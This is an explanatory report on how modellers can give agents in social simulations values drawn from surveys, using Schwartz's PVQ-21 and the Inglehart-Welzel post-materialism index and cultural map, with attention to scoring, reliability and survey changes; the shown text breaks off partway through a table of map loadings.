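# Using Schwartz's and Inglehart-Welzel's value theories to give simulated agents a population's values

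## What are the two value theories, and why give survey values to simulated agents?

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of a society made up of many individuals, called agents. Each agent has its own attributes, such as age and income, and acts step by step in response to its surroundings and other agents. Researchers use these models to test policies, such as a lockdown or a ban on petrol cars, before anyone adopts them. Some researchers now also give their agents values, which are broad goals, like security or independence, that a person treats as important across situations. They take the values from surveys, usually using one of two theories, one proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and the other developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

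Suppose a city wants to know how its residents would react to a night curfew. The modeller starts from a synthetic population, a set of artificial individuals whose combined characteristics match those of the real residents, usually in age, sex, income, household and similar attributes. In such a model, two 45-year-old women with the same job and rent are identical. If one cares most about safety and the other about running her own life, they will probably react differently to the curfew, but census data can't distinguish them. Adding more agents doesn't solve this. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) describes a simulation of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic with 8.4 million agents, whose attributes are demographic and income brackets at census resolution. In *Value-Enriched Population Synthesis*, Aguilera, Albertí and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing synthetic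 populations for Britain, the United States, Canada, the Paris region, Tallinn and several Australian cities, and found none that included what motivates people. They propose adding this information from value surveys, with Barcelona as their test case.

Adding survey values to agents is useful only if demographics such as age and income do not already determine them. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that nationality explains far more of the variation in the outlooks they study than education, occupation, income, gender or region does. In a model of one city, most residents share a nationality, so the modeller has only the weaker predictors left. This is a reason to take values from surveys rather than guess them from demographics. However, Schwartz argues in *Basic Human Values* that people adapt their values to their circumstances, which depend heavily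 on age, education and gender, so an agent's values have to fit the rest of its profile and should not be assigned at random.

### Values and attitudes

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as immigration or abortion. A value is more abstract, and Schwartz holds that each person also ranks their values, such as security, success and kindness, in an order that characterises them. He illustrates the link between values and attitudes with data from more than 35,000 Europeans, who in 2002–03 filled in a values questionnaire and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, while those who gave more weight to pleasure or to the welfare of everyone tended to agree more.

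Modellers often want to simulate a policy that no survey has asked about. A person's attitude to a ban on petrol cars is surely a better guide to their vote on that ban than any value, but it may not carry over to curfews, whereas a value might. Using values means that someone has to specify more steps between what the survey recorded and what the agent does. *The Human Values Scale*, a booklet from the European Social Survey, summarises a study of immigration by Eldad Davidov and colleagues that illustrates such steps. In data from 19 countries, people who cared about the welfare of all felt less threatened by immigration, while people who stressed conformity and tradition felt more threatened. Those who felt more threatened tended to have more negative attitudes to immigration. In most countries, values also had an effect on attitudes that was separate from the sense of threat.

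The literature does not consistently distinguish values from attitudes. Inglehart and Welzel call what they measure "mass attitudes" about as readily as values, and they infer their two dimensions from answers to questions about particular things.

### Two kinds of agent

A rule-based agent makes its choices by rules or formulas that the modeller wrote. *Effect of intervention policies in an agent based spatial epidemic model* (2022) applies one such model, originally developed to aid the government of Vietnam, to the region around the Indian city of Gwalior. Every agent has an age, a gender, an employment status and a disease status, which determine its daily activities. Each simulation step represents one hour, and a contagious agent infects others in the same building with a certain probability. To give these agents values, a modeller would add a number to each one and write a formula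 for its effect, for example how much a strong concern for conformity raises the chance of obeying a stay-at-home order. Anyone can read such a formula, though it may be wrong.

To create a language-model agent, the modeller writes a persona, a description of the person the model is to play. The model then produces that person's answers and actions, with no explicit formula to read. Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, turned 514 German survey respondents into agents in this way, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each persona contained 57 attributes, such as federal state, income, trust in government and concern about climate change. In this report's terms, most were attitudes and circumstances rather than values. Over 16 rounds, each representing three months, the agents rated from 1 to 6 their willingness to vote for a party that supports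 ending the approval of new combustion-engine cars. Every agent began with its human counterpart's answer, and between rounds it saw the current support in its state and in the country.

Support rose even in runs without an outside event. With German prompts and a neutrally worded summary, most agents who had started in the middle of the scale ended at 6, while with the equivalent English prompts, answers remained spread over levels 4 to 6. A real population might well shift too after seeing what others think, but its shift would not depend on the language of the researcher's instructions.

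### Two theories with different starting points

Schwartz set out his theory in 1992 to identify which basic goals people in all cultures recognise and which of those goals conflict. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. He arranges the values in a circle, placing goals that are easy to pursue together near each other and conflicting goals opposite each other. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (getting ahead) to self-transcendence (caring about other people and nature). The other runs from openness to change (independence and novelty) to conservation (safety, order and custom). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. According to Schwartz, people differ a great deal in which values they put first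 but very little in which values they find to be in conflict.

Western Europe had grown rich after the war, and in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) Inglehart asked whether affluence was changing the priorities of whole generations. He reasoned that people care most about their most important unmet need and tend to keep the priorities they form in youth. Those who grew up amid war and scarcity should therefore go on caring about order and prices, while their children, who could take prosperity for granted, should care more about free speech and a say in decisions. He and Welzel later widened this into an account of modernisation across the world. Their *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* uses surveys from 81 societies to place them on a chart, the Inglehart-Welzel map. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (roughly, religion, national pride and obedience) to secular-rational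 values, and they link movement along it to the shift from farming to industry. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (order, economic security and conformity) to self-expression values (participation, tolerance, trust and quality of life). In their account, the shift from industry to services and knowledge work drives movement along this axis. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis differently, as the degree to which people plan their lives free of obligations to kin.

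Schwartz began from the goals of individuals, while Inglehart began from change in whole societies. The two approaches overlap, since Inglehart's mechanism works through individuals and their needs, and Schwartz borrows Inglehart's argument about generations to predict that younger Europeans will care more about independence and less about security. The difference still matters a good deal for simulation, because a simulated agent is an individual. Schwartz designed his scheme to describe individuals, whereas Inglehart and Welzel designed their map to show where countries stand and how they move.

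### The surveys

Most of the data come from two programmes. The European Social Survey (ESS) has run every two years since 2002 and has included Schwartz's questionnaire every time. It randomly samples people aged 15 or over in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, and aims for around 1,500 interviews per country. GESIS, a German institute for social-science data, counts 54,673 respondents from 29 countries in the 2012 round. The survey targets a response rate of at least 70 per cent, but rates for face-to-face interviews have ranged from the low 20s to the low 70s, according to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection* page. The most recent complete round, for 2023/24, covers 31 countries, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 data now available* (2025).

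The ESS is replacing interviews with self-completion. In the 2025/26 round, a random half of each country's sample fills in the questionnaire alone, online or on paper, and from 2027/28 everyone will. Self-completion tends to draw in younger and more educated people. The values questionnaire is changing at the same time, from 21 items to 20 shorter ones in gender-neutral wording, as *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (2025) describes. A modeller who compares the new rounds with the old ones will have to check whether any differences come from changes in Europeans' values or from changes in the survey.

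The World Values Survey (WVS), which Inglehart founded in 1981, has a much wider reach, covering more than 120 societies in waves about five years apart. According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and was to run until 2026. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, states that the seventh wave surveyed adults aged 18 and over in private households, mostly through face-to-face interviews. The required effective sample was 1,200 per country, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by 15 per cent of the population. The ESS threshold is 5 per cent, so a language spoken by 10 per cent of the population requires a translation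 in the ESS but not in the WVS.

Both surveys leave out people who live in institutions or on the street. Both also use national samples, so a city with 5 per cent of its country's population would contribute about 75 people to a sample of 1,500. That is very few for learning how values vary by age, income and district at once.

### Four statistical ideas

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. In GESIS's analysis of the German answers from 2012, the importance of security correlates at .78 with the importance of conformity and at −.19 with the importance of stimulation, Schwartz's name for excitement and novelty. Germans who care about safety usually also care about following rules, and are slightly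 less keen on adventure.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A person who answers the same questions again a few weeks later should get much the same score if nothing has changed, and questions meant to capture the same value should agree with one another. Averages over many people can be far steadier than individual answers. When GESIS examined Germans' answers to the item about living in secure surroundings, on a six-point scale, the standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the mean) was 1.20. The mean of 2,958 such answers has a sampling error of only about 0.02, assuming simple random sampling. Countries' positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map are accordingly very stable, with correlations of .95 and .92 between one wave and the next on the two axes. These correlations don't show that an individual respondent's position is stable. Averaging also doesn't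 remove an error that everybody makes in the same direction, such as describing oneself as kinder than one is.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many answers. If people or countries that score high on one question also score high on five others, the six may reflect a single dimension. Inglehart and Welzel applied the method to 43 societies surveyed around 1990 and found that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries. The same two dimensions appeared again in the surveys of 1995–98, which added 23 countries, and in those of 2000–01. The researcher chooses which questions to include and names the resulting dimensions.

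The difference between a pattern among persons and a pattern among country averages causes the most trouble in simulations. For example, three people in one country might rate independence at 1, 2 and 3 and security at 3, 2 and 1, while three people in another rate independence at 4, 5 and 6 and security at 6, 5 and 4. Within each country the two goals are perfectly opposed. But both goals average 2 in the first country and 5 in the second, so between countries they appear to rise together. A relation at one level need not hold at the other, as the sociologist William Robinson pointed out around 1950 and Inglehart and Welzel accept. They add, rightly, that averages are still legitimate. Differences between national averages matter most for their purposes.

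For a simulated city, the spread of values around the national average matters most, and it is wide. Inglehart and Welzel write that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map, though most other nationalities lie at least one or two standard deviations from the Italian average. Two bell curves of equal width still share about 62 per cent of their area when their centres are one standard deviation apart, and 32 per cent when they are two apart. A modeller who placed every Italian agent at Italy's point on the map would match the national average but misrepresent nearly all individual Italians.

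### Three tests

Giving survey values to simulated agents raises three questions. The first is whether the questionnaire and its scoring measure values well. If they don't, a careful simulation can't make up for it. The second is whether the agent population has the right distribution of values, including their spread and their links with age, income and other characteristics, and not just the right average. The third is whether the agents then behave according to those values.

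A simulation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The German agents in Torkayesh and colleagues' study started with exactly the right distribution of support, because each agent copied a real respondent's answer, but they then moved away from it in ways that depended on the prompt.

The test of behaviour also needs a realistic standard. People only partly follow their values, so an agent that always followed its own would be a poor model of the people surveyed. In the ESS booklet, the sociologist Andrew Miles reports on fifteen behaviours in 25 European countries, including meeting friends, helping others and political activism. Values predicted some behaviour in every country, but more of it in countries with greater personal freedom, arguably because people there have more room to act on what they care about.

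## How does the PVQ-21 turn 21 answers into a value profile?

The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21), also called the Human Values Scale, is the values questionnaire in the ESS. It consists of 21 short portraits of people, and respondents say how much each person resembles them. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz designed it for the survey's first round and estimated that it would take five or six minutes to answer. The answers yield a score for each of his ten values.

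### Ten values in a circle

| Value | Its defining goal | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking for oneself and choosing one's own actions | 1, 11 |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | 3, 8, 19 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | 12, 18 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 9, 20 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | 7, 16 |
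| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | 5, 14 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2, 17 |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | 4, 13 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 10, 21 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 6, 15 |

The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so stimulation, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Achievement is next to power because someone who works for success often gains authority too, and roughly opposite benevolence because that person may neglect people who need help.

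The four higher-order values are the ends of the two axes. Openness to change covers self-direction and stimulation; conservation covers security, conformity and tradition; self-transcendence covers universalism and benevolence; and self-enhancement covers power and achievement. Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement, but Schwartz counts it as openness because it was closer to openness in about three quarters of more than 200 samples.

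The circle also implies that if a variable outside the questionnaire, such as age, correlates with one value, it should correlate similarly with the neighbouring values. Further round the circle, the correlation should weaken and then reverse. In GESIS's analysis of 29 countries, age correlates at .32 with tradition, .29 with conformity and .23 with security, then at −.14 with power, −.27 with achievement, −.29 with hedonism and −.32 with stimulation. The correlation then rises to −.05 for self-direction and .21 for universalism. The only irregularity is that benevolence, at .11, is lower than universalism. If age and values in a synthetic population don't follow a similar pattern, the modeller has probably assigned them wrongly.

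### From portraits to scores

Each portrait describes an unnamed person of the respondent's sex in two sentences. One of the power items begins "It is important to him to be rich", and one of the stimulation items begins "He looks for adventures and likes to take risks". The respondent picks one of six answers. Four express some likeness, from "very much like me" to "a little like me". The other two, "not like me" and "not like me at all", express none. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) defend this imbalance by arguing that people like to say values matter to them, so the scale needs finer distinctions at the "like me" end.

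In Schwartz's earlier questionnaire, people rated 56 abstract terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives, which those with little schooling found hard. For the portraits, Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. They also chose to ask respondents how similar the person in each portrait is to them. The reverse question, how similar they are to the person, might make respondents think about all their own traits, most of which have nothing to do with the portrait.

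The ESS records "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6. The researcher therefore subtracts each answer from 7, so that a high number means high importance, and then calculates:

value score = average of the items for that value

centred score = value score − average of all 21 items

Suppose two respondents both average 5.0 on the two benevolence items. The first averages 4.2 over all 21 items, so her centred score for benevolence is 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8. The second averages 5.4, so his is 5.0 − 5.4 = −0.4. Both said that kind and loyal people were like them, but benevolence ranks above most of her other goals and below most of his.

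### What centring removes

Schwartz gives two reasons for centring. People use answer scales differently, and some call nearly every portrait "like me". He also holds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition, conformity and security at the expense of hedonism and stimulation, so whether a person goes depends partly on how they rank these values against one another.

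A drawback of centring is that it removes any real difference in how much people care overall. Suppose one respondent gives both security items a 6 and everything else a 5, while another gives them a 3 and everything else a 2. Their centred profiles are identical, with security at about +0.9. This does no harm if the first respondent simply tends to agree. But if she really is more strongly motivated, two agents built from these profiles will behave alike where the two people would not. Centred scores give an agent the order of its priorities and the gaps between them, but not the strength of its motivation. That is probably enough for a model of how residents choose between two ways of spending an evening, but less adequate for a model of whether they respond to a new policy at all.

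Centring also constrains the scores. The top of the scale is 6, so a respondent who averages 5.4 can't score above +0.6 on any value, while one who averages 4.2 can reach +1.8. A person's centred scores also always sum to zero, if universalism counts three times and the other values twice. A modeller who draws an agent's ten centred scores independently will therefore create profiles that no respondent could have produced. Because of the zero sum, some scores must fall when others rise, which by itself pushes the average correlation between values to about −.1, so some of the conflict between values in centred data comes from the method. In the raw German data, GESIS finds a correlation of +.28 between achievement and benevolence, even though the theory treats them as opposed.

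GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people and for correlating a single value with another variable, but raw scores for regressions that include several values. If the weights in a rule-based agent's decision formula come from a regression on raw scores, the formula should use raw scores too.

### How reliable are the scores?

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of how closely the items for a value agree. It normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the items correlate more strongly or when there are more of them. The figures below are Schwartz's, from 11,128 respondents in Finland, Israel, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom in the first ESS round.

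| Higher-order value | Items | Alpha | Alpha of the values it combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 6 | .76 | Self-direction .45, stimulation .64, hedonism .75 |
| Conservation | 6 | .74 | Security .59, conformity .62, tradition .39 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | .68 | Universalism .55, benevolence .54 |
| Self-enhancement | 4 | .75 | Achievement .74, power .50 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch use .60 as the minimum reliability for a value with three items and .70 for a higher-order value. Six of the ten values fall below that standard, three of the four higher-order values meet it, and the fourth narrowly misses. GESIS reports a similar range in the 2012 data from 29 countries, from .40 for tradition to .72 for achievement. The range is wider across individual countries, from .15 for tradition in Denmark to .85 for hedonism in Bulgaria.

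The ESS's central team raised this problem before the survey began and asked whether more similar items were available. Schwartz replied that they were, but that using them would narrow what each value covers. For example, one tradition item is about being humble and modest, and the other is about following the customs of one's religion or family. Humble people don't always follow such customs, so the two items correlate weakly, but Schwartz wanted both because he sees both as submission to something outside the self. He wrote that high reliability for all ten values was impossible with only 21 items, and that good alphas for the four higher-order values were a more reasonable goal.

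A low alpha can therefore mean that the items cover different things rather than that people answer at random. Retests help to distinguish the two. Students in Israel and Germany answered a longer version of the questionnaire twice, two and six weeks apart respectively, and their tradition scores correlated at .81 and .80. How far a modeller can trust one agent's score depends heavily on which reliability figure is used. Raw tradition scores in the 29 countries have a standard deviation of about one point. With a reliability of .40, the typical error in a person's score is about 0.8 of a point, as large as the +0.8 in the benevolence example. With .80, it is just under half a point. The true reliability for a general population answering two items may well lie between these figures.

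The better alphas of the higher-order values should also be interpreted cautiously, because much of the improvement comes from having more items. Six items that correlated only as weakly as the two self-direction items would still have an alpha of .71.

### Why neighbouring values merge

Besides reliability, which concerns the items within a value, a modeller needs to know whether the values are distinct from one another. Researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items reflect which value, check how well the data fit, and estimate how closely two values would correlate if the items contained no measurement error. For Germany, GESIS reports latent correlations of .98 for achievement and power, .92 for conformity and tradition, .83 for benevolence and universalism, and .81 for stimulation and hedonism. At .98, an error-free measure of how much Germans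 value achievement would almost completely predict how much they value power.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, found that in each of the 20 countries in the first ESS round, at least two pairs of values were so closely related that the model could not separate them, so they combined the values in those pairs. This left five to eight distinct values, depending on the country. For all countries together, they used seven: power combined with achievement, conformity with tradition, universalism with benevolence, and security, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism separately. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, tried the same seven-value model on the second round and could apply it jointly to only 14 of the 25 countries.

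Of the 61 pairs of values that Davidov and colleagues merged in individual countries, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Only about a quarter of all possible pairs are neighbours, so this is strong evidence that Schwartz has the order right, but not that the PVQ-21 distinguishes neighbouring values.

Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, objected that the trouble came from the choice of items and not from the values themselves. Their example is power and achievement in the United Kingdom. The two power items, about being rich and about getting respect, correlate at only .31. The two achievement items correlate at .59. But power items correlate with achievement items at about .42 on average, so wealth and respect each have more to do with success than with each other. If each pair of items reflects a single value, the latent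 correlation is roughly the average correlation across the two values divided by the square root of the product of the correlations within them:

.42 ÷ √(.31 × .59) ≈ .98

A weak correlation between the power items makes the denominator small and pushes the estimate towards 1, or even above it, which is impossible for a real correlation. Using German data from the full 40-item questionnaire, Knoppen and Saris found that the values correlated much more strongly when they took only the items the ESS had chosen than when they used the full set. A different selection of items did not have this effect. For example, two items about being in charge would measure power more directly than one about money. They also asked what a merged score for power and achievement represents, which matters when writing a rule for an agent that is ambitious but has no wish to dominate.

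Adding items does not solve the problem by itself, however. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013), Schwartz and his two earlier critics report that the 40-item questionnaire has the same problem. They propose using its items to measure 15 narrower values, each with more closely related content.

The merging is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like the colour circle. Davidov and colleagues call the division into ten values "an arbitrary convenience". If there is no natural border between achievement and power, we shouldn't expect a short questionnaire to find one. Multidimensional scaling of the same data did separate the values in most countries. This method draws a map on which strongly correlated items are close together, and in 15 of the 20 countries the map could be divided into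 ten regions, one for each value. But a researcher can draw a line between two groups of points even when they almost touch, so separate regions don't guarantee that two scores for one person carry separate information. The continuum is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a modeller who wants an agent's power score to mean something different from its achievement score.

### Ten scores or four?

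The case for keeping ten separate values is that they relate differently to other variables. In GESIS's data, age correlates at −.27 with achievement but only −.14 with power, even though the two values have a latent correlation of .98 in Germany. Religiosity correlates at .27 with tradition and .08 with security, though both are conservation values. Schwartz also gave Israeli students both his older questionnaire and a longer set of portraits. Each of the ten values correlated more highly with its counterpart in the other questionnaire (.44 to .70) than with any of the other nine.

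Some of these differences may be specific to single items rather than values. Older people might care less about being admired but still want respect. Even so, combining the items loses information that a model may need. If agents have to vote on a ban on petrol cars, for example, the most relevant item is the one about looking after the environment. It makes up a third of the universalism score but only a fifth of the self-transcendence score, which also includes two items about helping and being loyal to people nearby.

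For single agents, though, four scores are the safer default. Each rests on four to six answers, and the neighbouring values that merge mostly fall within the same score. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* (Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues, 2024) tested a 17-item questionnaire built for these four values in a large German panel, and found acceptable reliability and correlations of .65 to .69 between people's scores a year apart. The seven-value solution is a poor compromise for single agents because it deals with the overlap but still leaves security, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism with only two items each.

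Ten scores are easier to justify for describing groups, where errors in individual answers largely average out, or when a rule depends on a single value, such as tradition in a model of religious observance. A modeller who uses ten scores for individual agents should also run the simulation with four and check whether the result holds. This is easy if each agent keeps the 21 answers of a real respondent, because the modeller can compute either set of scores from them.

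### Nineteen values and a new ESS scale

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. They split six of the original ten. Universalism, for example, became concern for equality and justice, tolerance, and care for nature, and power became dominance over people and control of resources. They also added humility and "face" (the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation). The questionnaire for this version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 single-sentence items, three for each value.

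Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, from every inhabited continent and in 32 language versions. In the combined data, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. The four higher-order values had an alpha above .70 in every group. The original ten values had an average alpha of .76, compared with .57 for the PVQ-21. Of the 19 values, 15 had an alpha above .60 in at least 41 groups, but personal security did in only 16 and humility, the weakest, in only four. The three self-enhancement values were also hard to tell apart in many groups, particularly in less developed societies. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest may matter less to people where resources are scarce.

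The PVQ-RR is the better instrument, but these data are less useful for building a population. Most of the samples were convenience samples of whoever the local researchers could recruit, and in many groups the average age was in the low twenties. A modeller who needs agents that resemble a country's residents still depends on random samples like those of the ESS, whose questionnaire has no room for the PVQ-RR's 57 items.

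The ESS introduced a new 20-item scale in its 2025/26 round in an attempt to cover the refined theory's 19 values without lengthening the questionnaire. According to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, the scale has two items for achievement and one for each of the other 18 values, and researchers can compute either 10 or 19 scores from it. When a value has only one item, researchers can't check whether answers about that value are consistent across items. This applies to 18 of the 19 values, and to stimulation, hedonism and tradition in the 10-score version.

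Every item now begins "It is important to this person", and all but the tradition item are one sentence long. The ESS's central team had worried from the start that respondents might agree with one half of a two-sentence item but not the other. In the original pilot, the team split three items in half and found that the halves correlated between .85 and .95 after correction for measurement error. This suggests that the two-sentence format did little harm, but it did not improve the answers either.

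The developers also added the word "now" to the instructions, so respondents rate how much each person is like them now. They made the change after interviews with 21 people in Germany, in which Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they had become since.

The main difficulty for existing models is that some scores have kept their names but changed their content. For example, someone who is very modest but cares little for custom would rate the old tradition items 6 and 2, giving her a tradition score of 4.0. In the new scale, modesty belongs to humility and tradition has a single item about following traditions, so she would probably score about 2. In the power score, an item about making others comply has replaced the old one about getting respect.

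*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* states that old and new scores are not directly comparable. It also says that the relative importance of the values is expected to stay largely the same, but this had not been tested when the paper appeared in November 2025. A decision formula estimated on PVQ-21 scores may therefore give wrong results when agents receive scores from the new scale, and a fall in tradition scores between the last round with the old scale and the first with the new one would not show that Europeans had become less traditional. Converting one set of scores into the other would require data from people who had answered both versions. Without such data, a modeller who wants to follow values over time should end the series with the 2023/24 round, and one who builds agents from the new data should re-estimate the formulas.

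## How do the post-materialism index and the Inglehart-Welzel map place a person or a country?

A modeller can also use two measures from Inglehart's work, which are coarser than the PVQ-21's ten scores and easy to confuse with each other. The post-materialism index sorts people into three types by which political goals they put first. The Inglehart-Welzel map gives a position on two axes, which Inglehart and Welzel derived from country averages on ten questions. The index is one of those ten, so its weaknesses also affect the map.

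### Four goals, three types

Interviewers ask what the country's aims should be for the next ten years or so. Respondents choose the most important of four goals, and then the second most important:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

People who pick order and prices, in either sequence, count as materialists. People who pick a say in decisions and free speech count as post-materialists. Everyone else is "mixed".

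Four goals make six possible pairs, and four of the six are mixed. If everyone answered at random, 67 per cent would come out as mixed and 17 per cent as each of the other types. Real results can be similar. In *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) put the standard question to about 700 Canadians in 1996 and classified 25 per cent as materialists and 17 per cent as post-materialists, which leaves 58 per cent mixed. The similarity doesn't show that the Canadians were guessing, but the mixed group will include people who care about both kinds of goal and people who gave the question little thought, and the index can't separate them.

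A longer version has 12 goals in three sets of four, each with two materialist and two post-materialist goals. The added materialist goals include economic growth and fighting crime, and the added post-materialist goals include more say at work and a society where ideas count. *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012) gives a post-materialist goal 2 points if the respondent ranks it first in its set and 1 point if second. Following Inglehart, it leaves out one goal, more beautiful cities and landscapes, because that goal does not clearly measure post-materialism. One set therefore has only one post-materialist goal to score, and the maximum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

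Careless answers are much less likely to produce an extreme score on the long index than on the short one. A person who answers at random has a 1 in 6 chance of counting as a post-materialist on the short index, but only a 1 in 144 chance of scoring 8 on the long one (1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4). Random answers to the long index give an average score of 3.75, and most scores fall near the middle of the scale.

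### Scarcity and upbringing

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, bases his argument about generations on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs, and the socialisation hypothesis is that they largely keep the priorities of their youth. Which needs are pressing depends on how secure people feel, so both income and a welfare state can affect their priorities. Together, the hypotheses imply that new prosperity changes a society's priorities after a long delay. The first people to grow up in it reach voting age 15 or 20 years after it begins, and the society's priorities then shift as they replace older generations.

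In 1970, surveys in six Western European countries found 12 materialists for every post-materialist among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those under 25. Surveys from a single year could not show whether the young would become more materialist as they aged. Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts until 2006 and found no sign that they did. Most cohorts were slightly more post-materialist at the end than at the start. But people born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before, which he attributes to rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment.

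If Inglehart is right, agents in a simulation that runs for decades should keep their type as they age, and each new generation should get its own mix of types. If a modeller assigned types by age instead, today's 40-year-olds would in 30 years have the same mix as today's 70-year-olds.

Duch and Taylor (1993) tested whether economic conditions early in life affect how people rank the goals, using data collected in eight Western European countries between 1973 and 1984. They found no effect, and pointed instead to education and economic conditions at the time of the survey. Inglehart and Welzel see education partly as a sign of a secure upbringing, since children from economically secure families are the most likely to go on to higher education. Both views predict that educated people will be more post-materialist, so a correlation with education can't show which is right.

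### Do the answers reflect values or the economy?

The only economic goal in the short index is fighting rising prices. A person who worries about unemployment has no suitable goal to choose, and anyone who doesn't choose prices can't count as a materialist. Clarke and colleagues argue that this explains much of the apparent rise of post-materialism since the early 1980s, when inflation fell in many Western countries and unemployment rose.

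They tested this directly in a Canadian experiment, when inflation was 1.6 per cent and unemployment was 9.7 per cent. A random half of the respondents received the standard question, and the other half received a version with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices".

| | Prices version | Jobs version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the economic goal first | 15% | 52% |
| Materialist | 25% | 38% |
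| Mixed | 58% | 51% |
| Post-materialist | 17% | 11% |

Clarke and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments in Germany in 1996 and 1997. Earlier work by Clarke and others had found that post-materialists became more common in eight Western European countries as unemployment rose. If the index measures what it is meant to, the scarcity hypothesis predicts the opposite. Inglehart and his co-authors replied that the relationship disappears once the analysis includes a steady upward trend, which they take to represent younger generations replacing older ones. Their critics answered that such a trend might equally represent the fall in inflation and rise in unemployment over the same years.

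Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, accept that inflation influences the answers, but report that a substantial shift towards post-materialism remains after controlling for it. Inglehart's later cohort analysis supports them, since the differences between generations persisted for 35 years while prices rose and fell. But this evidence concerns the long-term trend, whereas Clarke and colleagues' experiment tested how many people the index assigns to each type at one moment. Their result on that point seems secure, and it matters more for building a population. Agents built from the jobs version would include 50% more materialists than agents built from the prices version, although the two halves of the sample differed only by chance.

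### Do a person's two choices belong together?

Someone who names order as the most important goal counts as a materialist only if they choose prices second, and a random choice among the three remaining goals would be prices one time in three. If people really have materialist or post-materialist priorities, matching pairs should be more common than that. Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, compared actual answers with a chance baseline of this kind and found that the answers increasingly did not differ from it. They also found that the index could not predict people's positions on political and social issues that these priorities are supposed to influence.

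Inglehart and Abramson object that Davis and Davenport make unwarranted assumptions about how answers should be related when respondents must choose between goals. They also report that the index predicts people's positions well, and Beckers and colleagues cite several other studies in which it predicts political and moral attitudes.

The differences between countries are too large for pure guesswork, which would produce equal numbers of materialists and post-materialists. Inglehart reports 55 materialists for every post-materialist in Pakistan, and five post-materialists for every materialist in Sweden. But such ratios don't show that an individual's choices belong together. If everyone in a country drew two goals at random from a bag in which order and prices were each four times as common as each of the other two goals, about 53 per cent of people would be materialists and 2 per cent post-materialists,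 a ratio of 24 to 1. The ratio would correctly show which goals are popular there, but a resident's type would reveal nothing lasting about that resident.

The index is therefore safer for describing a country than for giving an agent a personality. A modeller who uses the longer version can at least check whether people's choices in one set of goals predict their choices in the other two. Davis, Dowley and Silver (1999) did this with WVS data in *Postmaterialism in world societies*.

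### Ten questions and two axes

The map uses the four-goal index and nine other questions. The table shows the answers that count towards the traditional and survival ends of the axes, with the loadings Inglehart and Welzel report. A loading is the correlation between a question and an axis.

| Axis | Answer | Loading, countries | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in my life | .91 | .70 |
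| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | .88 | .61 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | .82 | .61 |
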